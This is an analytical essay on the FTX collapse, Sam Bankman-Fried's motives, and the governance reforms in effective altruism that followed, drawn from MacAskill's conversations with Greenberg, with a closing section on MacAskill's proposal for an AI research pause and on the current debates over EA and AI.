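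Looking back over 2022, MacAskill could find two hints of trouble. In the middle of the year Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he wanted to give less than planned, but he still meant to give about $100 million over the next year, and cryptocurrency prices had fallen. Then in September the writer Michael Lewis, who was following Bankman-Fried for a book, mentioned that FTX was raising money from Saudi investors. MacAskill found this odd enough to ask Singh whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no.

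It is believable that MacAskill didn't know. Lewis had access to almost everything and noticed nothing, and employees close to the inner circle kept large sums on the exchange, which they would have been unlikely to do if they suspected theft. But an adviser could have taken the risk of fraud seriously without evidence of a crime. MacAskill has since learned, from an analysis by Ben West, that 1% or 2% of the companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator turn out to involve fraud, much more than he would have guessed. An adviser could have started from that figure before knowing anything about FTX, then raised it because the business was lightly regulated and its founder's former colleagues called him reckless. Those odds would have justified planning for the money to stop, though not calling anyone a criminal.

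### Was the altruism fake?

If Bankman-Fried only pretended to care about EA, his motives are easy to explain, because his good works were a cover for theft. He gave this view some support days after the bankruptcy, when he agreed with a journalist that much, but not all, of his talk about ethics had been a front. Critics also accuse him of posing as frugal while living in a penthouse at one of the most expensive resorts in the Bahamas.

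The penthouse is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bankman-Fried didn't hide it. A flattering Bloomberg profile described it and a YouTube film showed it. MacAskill, who visited, saw no yachts or wild parties, only people who worked all the time and played chess and video games in the evenings. Singh told him that the island had few mid-range properties with enough room and security. But Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud, so his explanation isn't very reliable, and MacAskill has since noticed an old interview in which Bankman-Fried said nice apartments were a luxury he liked.

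The best evidence that Bankman-Fried was sincere comes from before he had a fortune or a reputation to protect. He was about 20 when MacAskill met him, had been active on a forum about utilitarian ethics, and was campaigning for veganism. Six months later he had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. Once he worked there, he gave away about half his income, by MacAskill's guess, at a time when hardly anyone had heard of EA. MacAskill said that if Bankman-Fried was faking, it was "the most wild long con ever".

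Greenberg, too, thinks that Bankman-Fried very likely believed in EA's principles, or at least in utilitarianism. The remark to the journalist is consistent with that, since people who believe in a cause can also exploit it for publicity. But even if he was sincere as a student, he may not have stayed so once he was a billionaire. MacAskill granted that power may have changed Bankman-Fried's motives while he still believed he was acting for a good cause.

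### Little empathy, little guilt

A person can believe in doing good without having the feelings that stop most people from doing harm. Greenberg uses the term *deficiency of affective experience* (DAE) for having little or no emotional empathy and little or no guilt. Someone with DAE might watch an animal suffer and feel nothing, yet still accept the argument that its suffering is bad. The term is his own and isn't a medical diagnosis, though he describes DAE as one component of psychopathy.

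Greenberg interviewed people who knew Bankman-Fried, wrote a long essay on his personality, and thinks it reasonably likely that he has DAE. In a passage that Lewis quotes in *Going Infinite*, Bankman-Fried wrote, "I don't feel pleasure or love or pride or devotion." Elsewhere he called his empathy fake. After the collapse, Constance Wang, FTX's chief operating officer, investigated what had happened and concluded that he had no empathy. Several of the people Greenberg interviewed described him as very manipulative. One said that he pursued women in the office and sometimes pushed them into unimportant jobs once he lost interest, though Greenberg cautioned that it was hard to be certain of this.

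MacAskill answered "maybe". He agreed that Bankman-Fried seemed emotionally flat, but said that depression, autism, ADHD or the drug Adderall might explain it. Greenberg replied that autistic and depressed people generally have plenty of empathy, though autistic people sometimes misread what others are feeling. After the Alameda walkout, Bankman-Fried wrote tens of thousands of words about his mistakes. MacAskill thought this might be remorse, despite some notable omissions, but Greenberg said that people can regret a mistake intellectually without feeling guilty about it.

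The private writing is the most telling evidence, because Bankman-Fried wasn't writing it for the public. But the passage describes a lack of pleasure and love, which severe depression can also cause, and it doesn't mention guilt. Wang already knew about the fraud when she reached her verdict. MacAskill said that the fraud itself was the biggest piece of evidence for DAE and that the match wasn't obvious without it, so using DAE to explain the fraud is close to circular.

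Even proof that Bankman-Fried had DAE would not fully explain the fraud. Greenberg suggested that certain character traits might make someone in his position five or ten times as likely to commit a massive fraud. If the usual rate were 1%, a tenfold increase would bring it to 10%, so nine in ten founders with those traits would still not commit one.

### Betting the world

Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023) assumes that Bankman-Fried was a sincere effective altruist and blames that sincerity for his crimes. It argues that he broke the law to have more to give away, and saw no contradiction because EA grows out of a theory on which the ends justify the means. This reasoning is an example of *naive utilitarianism*, which means acting on your own estimate of the best consequences, even when it breaks ordinary moral rules,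 without allowing for the chance that you are wrong.

Bankman-Fried had an unusual attitude to risk. Greenberg recalled an interview in which Bankman-Fried more or less said that he would take a bet with a slightly positive expected value even if losing would destroy the world.

Repeating such a bet shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a gambler stakes everything, double or nothing, with a 51% chance of winning. Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets:

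expected wealth = 1.02^10 ≈ 1.22 times the starting sum

chance of having anything left = 0.51^10 ≈ 0.12%

The gambler is ruined about 839 times out of 840, and expected wealth has gone up by 22% only because the money grows 1,024-fold the remaining time.

Most people would refuse, because a second million would improve their lives less than the first did. A donor giving away small sums has more reason to accept, since the second million would save roughly as many strangers as the first. But someone giving away billions will use up the best opportunities and have to move on to worse ones. The show notes for episode 133 recommend a post by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, on why he disagreed with Bankman-Fried about this. A gambler who wanted the fastest long-run growth from a series of these bets would stake only 2% of their money on each.

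A taste for risk might explain why Bankman-Fried would gamble everything he owned, but to gamble his customers' deposits he also had to set aside the rule against stealing. Ellison testified at trial that he had told her rules like "don't steal" didn't work within utilitarianism, and that what mattered was maximising utility. She was cooperating with prosecutors, which gave her a reason to blame him, but she had also been close to him for years.

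MacAskill had feared that the trial would reveal a spreadsheet titled something like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". It didn't, and Greenberg agreed that nobody has evidence of such a calculation. MacAskill also found an old Facebook exchange about an Eliezer Yudkowsky essay, which argues that even committed consequentialists should keep to moral rules because people are bad at calculating when to break them. Bankman-Fried had commented that this was obvious, so he knew the standard argument against naive utilitarianism, at least before FTX.

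MacAskill's other argument, that the fraud was too harmful for any utilitarian to have thought it worthwhile, is less convincing. Naive utilitarians miscalculate the consequences of their actions, and one who expects to pay the money back before anyone notices will leave out most of the harm.

He still worried that utilitarian ideas had contributed indirectly. Bankman-Fried may have felt that his donations entitled him to bend the rules elsewhere, an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*, though MacAskill didn't know how well the experiments on it replicate. Or Bankman-Fried may just have got into the habit of not thinking much about what could go wrong.

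### Fraud without a calculation

The book that helped MacAskill most was *Why They Do It*, by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that white-collar criminals are rarely bad people whom everyone should have spotted, and rarely weigh the pros and cons of a crime. Often they don't think they are committing fraud. They do something borderline, it works, people praise them, and nobody tells them to stop. The victims are far away and the harm comes later, so moving the victims' money feels like changing numbers on a screen, not like hitting someone. One of Soltes's examples is the investor Ben Horowitz, who nearly adopted a payment scheme that sent other people to prison, but his lawyer advised him against it.

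Much of this fits FTX. MacAskill thinks success corrupted Bankman-Fried, whose early gambles kept succeeding until he no longer cared when other people disagreed with him. The appeals court's ruling also makes the account easier to believe, because under the law a person can commit fraud while fully intending to return the money. If Bankman-Fried told himself that Alameda was only borrowing the deposits, he may never have consciously decided to steal.

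But Soltes talked to convicted executives, who would probably rather look careless than calculating. MacAskill admitted that other people's crimes were limited evidence about Bankman-Fried's, because Bankman-Fried was so unusual. Thoughtlessness also can't explain the final week, when Bankman-Fried tweeted that customers' assets were fine and then deleted the tweets. Most likely, he started using the deposits without admitting to himself that it was theft, and lied deliberately once he couldn't pay them back.

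## What did the episodes say effective altruism should change, and has it changed?

If Bankman-Fried slid into using customers' deposits without admitting that it was theft, someone with the right to inspect FTX's accounts might have stopped him early. MacAskill had heard that FTX didn't have a board of directors. On Clearer Thinking, he and Greenberg agreed that better oversight would help prevent such frauds, but disagreed about how far anyone should also try to judge the character of the people in charge.

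### Character or oversight

MacAskill said you can guess whether someone will behave badly by asking whether they are a bad person, or by asking who oversees them, who tells them when they are wrong, and what they stand to gain. Eugene Soltes's book on white-collar crime had led him to put more weight on oversight. Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge Ponzi scheme, had chaired the NASDAQ stock exchange. A list of bad characters in finance drawn up beforehand would probably have missed many of the big fraudsters, whereas it is easy to find out whether a company has a board.

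He thought a discussion of Bankman-Fried's character in 2021 would have been just as inconclusive, partly because Bankman-Fried often seemed honest even when it didn't help him. For example, when an interviewer asked how much he might spend to stop Donald Trump from winning in 2024, he said possibly as much as a billion dollars, and the answer made news.

Greenberg thinks character and incentives multiply each other. A few people wouldn't steal even if they were starving, and a few will steal when they have no need to. Most are in between, and oversight keeps them honest by making them more likely to be caught if they steal. But he would also try to spot the dangerous few. He said he had sometimes strongly suspected someone within a day of meeting them and been right, though he granted that he might have forgotten the times he was wrong. MacAskill accepted that some traits probably raise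 the risk five or ten times. But he doubted that anyone could measure them, since people can lie on personality tests, and a bar high enough to exclude every bad character might exclude most chief executives.

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that 1% of all founders commit fraud, and that 5% of founders have a trait that makes them ten times as likely to do it as the rest. If *r* is the rate among founders without the trait, then

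0.05 × 10*r* + 0.95 × *r* = 1%, so *r* ≈ 0.69%

Among 10,000 founders, that gives:

| | Founders | Frauds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 500 | 34 | 6.9% |
| Without the trait | 9,500 | 66 | 0.7% |

Greenberg is right that the trait matters, since the 5% of founders who have it commit a third of the frauds. But barring all 500 would leave two thirds of the frauds in place and shut out 466 people who would never have committed one. Identifying exactly those 500 would also take a perfect test. A test that flagged 80% of founders with the trait and 10% of those without it would flag 1,350 founders, only about one in 40 of whom would commit fraud.

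Oversight that halved everyone's risk of committing fraud would prevent 50 frauds without barring anyone. It would prevent ten times as many frauds per founder among those with the trait as among those without it, so even a rough idea of someone's character helps in deciding where to send auditors.

MacAskill went too far when he said that, if character and governance multiply, good governance will stop even someone of bad character from doing anything really bad. Only nearly perfect governance would do that, and a founder who dislikes oversight will try to avoid it. Bankman-Fried could largely decide whether FTX had a proper board.

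In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this using 614 fraud cases at American start-ups backed by venture capital. Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors controlled it or shared control, and the pattern held in comparisons of the same company at different times. Governance had 5.6 times as much predictive power as the founders' characteristics. This is good evidence for MacAskill's side, but the founder characteristics they studied were things like age, gender, education and experience. They did not measure empathy or guilt, so Greenberg's claim remains untested.

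MacAskill also said he would trust venture capitalists less. An investor loses the same amount whether a start-up fails honestly or through fraud, but a charity publicly associated with the founder loses far more if the failure involves fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that newly public companies with venture backing were 54% more likely to face fraud charges than comparable companies without it.

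Listeners who discussed the episode online found MacAskill's contrast too sharp. A person who can't see that taking customers' money is wrong seems to have a defect of character. Madoff was also an awkward example. Soltes writes that Madoff, shortly after hearing that his son had died, called him and soon turned the conversation to interest rates. MacAskill can reply that nobody had picked Madoff out before the fraud came out, and Soltes formed his impression of him only afterwards.

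It is harder to answer the listener who asked why MacAskill learned about the missing board so late. If a board is so easy to check for, he or Nick Beckstead could have asked about it in late 2021, before MacAskill began advising the foundation. Bankman-Fried might have lied, but a board is harder to invent than a reassuring story. Greenberg didn't press MacAskill on what checks they had made.

### How common is fraud?

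MacAskill's two base rates come from counts by Ben West, and the original figures are narrower than they sounded on the podcast. Of the 3,951 companies that Y Combinator had backed, West found five with major allegations of fraud, or about 0.1%. Three of the five were among the roughly 400 companies worth more than $100 million:

3 ÷ 400 = 0.75%

West rounded this to 1% and, allowing for missed cases, put the rate at 1% to 2%. So the figure MacAskill quoted applies only to the most valuable companies, covers serious allegations as well as proven fraud, and is based on three cases. It has still held up well. Dyck and colleagues found that 1.85% of venture-backed American start-ups that had raised at least $10 million were involved in detected fraud, which includes some lawsuits that courts dismissed.

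West's other count was of people who have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. West and a colleague searched for lawsuits and crimes involving 115 of the 232 signatories:

- 41% had faced some substantial allegation, financial, sexual or other.
- 25% had faced an allegation of financial misconduct.
- 10% had lost a case about it, in either a civil or a criminal court.
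- 4% had spent at least a day in prison.

One critic objected that a civil judgment needs much less proof than a conviction, and that about 5% of Americans go to prison at some point. Another pointed out that West had no comparison group of billionaires who hadn't signed. The count therefore can't show that generous billionaires are less honest than others, but it's also no reason to think they are more honest.

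### What MacAskill wanted to change

MacAskill saw effective altruists giving away their money and going vegan, and assumed they would have integrity as well. Bankman-Fried and Nishad Singh encouraged this belief by saying that FTX held itself to higher standards than its rivals, because it wanted to be regulated and would look hypocritical otherwise. MacAskill now calls this way of thinking *EA exceptionalism*. Unless he has good evidence to the contrary, he assumes that effective altruists are average in every respect except their wish to do good and the thought they put into it.

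MacAskill also wants the movement to describe itself differently, with honesty, humility and cooperation at the front. Its early advocates stressed what was new about EA and mentioned *side constraints* only as an afterthought. These are moral rules, such as not stealing, that you may not break merely because breaking them seems to do more good.

Bankman-Fried's early writing shows why this might matter. In May 2012 he wrote online that he could go around stealing because he would spend the money better than its owners, but that this wouldn't be utilitarian because he might end up in jail. A rule against stealing that depends on the risk of jail no longer applies once someone thinks they won't get caught.

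Greenberg had noticed that young effective altruists are often "gung ho" about utilitarianism, while senior ones talk about side constraints and moral uncertainty. MacAskill put his own confidence in utilitarianism at about 3%. One listener found the number misleading, because MacAskill puts a large share of his confidence in the possibility that no moral view is correct, and another large share in views nobody has thought of yet. Among the moral views people hold, he is evenly split on whether only consequences matter. Another listener argued that moral confidence isn't the danger, because a person can be certain that better outcomes are preferable and still distrust their own calculations about when to break a rule.

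MacAskill's other proposals were about organisation. He wanted to split up the legal body that housed most of the central EA projects, and he didn't think the movement should have a figurehead, any more than science does. In November 2022 he was a trustee of that body, an adviser to the Future Fund, and EA's closest thing to a spokesman, and each role made the others harder. While promoting *What We Owe the Future*, he had begun to feel like a politician. He wanted to say publicly that he wasn't sure whether some AI safety research was any good, but felt pressure not to upset the people doing it.

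### What Effective Ventures did

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities in Britain and the United States that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and about ten other projects. Zach Robinson took over the American charity in January 2023 and later became head of the CEA too. He writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that neither charity had a chief executive when FTX failed, and that in mid-2022 there was only one in-house lawyer.

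Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. Robinson's *EV updates* (2023) reports that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed that this summary was accurate. Effective Ventures has not published the details because it doesn't want to expose people who spoke in confidence or give up its legal privileges.

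This answers who knew about a crime, but many people in the movement wanted to know who had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried. Rebecca Kagan resigned from the Effective Ventures board over how its leaders had acted before and after the collapse. The forum post *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* includes her call for an external, public investigation. Robinson replied that the people with the most to tell have the least reason to cooperate and would want promises of secrecy that would stop the investigator from publishing anything convincing. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost over $750,000 in legal fees.

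He may be right that another investigation would turn up little. But Effective Ventures could have let Mintz publish graded answers to specific questions, such as whether a trustee had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty, without naming any witness. For months after the collapse, staff and trustees also needed approval to say anything publicly about FTX, and lawyers repeatedly advised against letting MacAskill publish his account. Robinson thinks the policy may have prevented lawsuits but admits that it damaged trust.

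The two charities paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to the total they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales, found no improper conduct by the trustees of Effective Ventures. But it found that two of them had ties to the FTX Foundation, that it wasn't always clear which organisation they were acting for, and that the charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest. Robinson names the two as MacAskill and Beckstead. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the finding of no wrongdoing. What the Commission described was still poor governance by MacAskill's own standard.

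Most of the promised changes have happened. Effective Ventures has replaced every member of both its boards, and board candidates now go through reference checks and declare conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can became independent of Effective Ventures on 31 August 2024, and 80,000 Hours (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had left too. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the centre was the last project still in Effective Ventures and hoped to leave by the middle of the year.

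But legal separation does not by itself spread power. The CEA merged with the grantmaker EA Funds in July 2025, grew from 42 to 66 staff that year, and wants a leading role in setting the movement's common goals. Robinson ran both the CEA and the American charity that housed it, though he wrote that ideally two people would do those jobs. MacAskill had warned against this kind of overlap.

Effective Ventures also began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubts that this would have exposed FTX. He thinks that would have required a financial audit by experts. The screening service relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had no such record. Robinson says the charity now also gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, so it has adopted some of Greenberg's approach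 as well as MacAskill's.

Financial rules are a duller reform but may do more good. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Effective Ventures has since set rules on when projects may spend and how much they must keep in reserve. These rules limit the damage from a donor's collapse even if nobody predicts it.

These rules don't bind the rest of the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, recently hired Caroline Ellison as an administrator, which caused considerable uproar. Someone who trusts oversight could defend giving her a supervised job, but the hire is harder to reconcile with screening people by their past conduct.

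MacAskill once put the chance that FTX's collapse would end EA at about 20%, but EA survived. The CEA says participation in its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025.

### Should AI take over the movement?

By the time of episode 206, MacAskill was working on AI. He wanted to know how the world could cope if AI packed centuries of technological progress into a few years. He worried about losing control of AI systems, but also about dictators who might not need human soldiers or police, a possible race between countries to claim oceans and space for solar power, and what rights to give digital minds.

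Even so, he told Greenberg that it would be an enormous loss if EA came to mean nothing but concern about AI. He thought AI that transforms the economy might be a long way off or never come, in which case the world would still need people who think hard about how to help others. If it came soon, he thought they would be useful on the stranger problems, while AI safety grew into a field of its own.

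MacAskill also applied the lesson of FTX to AI companies. He thinks oversight and incentives to be safe matter more than having the good guys in charge, which some people consider the main thing.

MacAskill's most specific proposal was to pause when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. Experts would agree on benchmarks in advance, for example that research is moving four times as fast as it would without AI's help. When AI reached them, the leading country, perhaps the United States, would stop developing its most advanced systems for one month and hold a convention on what to do next. Any other country that paused could attend. By then people would know much more about what was coming and could use AI to help think it through. He wasn't sure whether a pause in 2024 would be good or bad.

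Setting the benchmarks early makes sense, because he expects the moment to look underwhelming. But a month is very little time for governments to agree on anything, and under the plan the leading country would have to stop just when it has the most to gain by continuing. If progress were running at four times the normal speed, a one-month pause would set that country back by about four months of ordinary progress.

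In August 2024 the CEA took a similar view of EA's purpose and recommitted itself to promoting EA's principles. The public debate has moved away from those principles. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Trump administration was attacking EA for promoting AI "doom". That September the US Department of War posted that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) responded by citing donations through GiveWell that he expects to save over 340,000 lives. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argued that many members, even among those working on AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone.

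Other critics care more about where the money comes from. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the AI company Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that its stock market listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies any link with EA, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). If Torres is right about the money, much of EA's funding will again depend on the value of one young company, and charities that spend against that money before it arrives will be taking the same risk they took with FTX.
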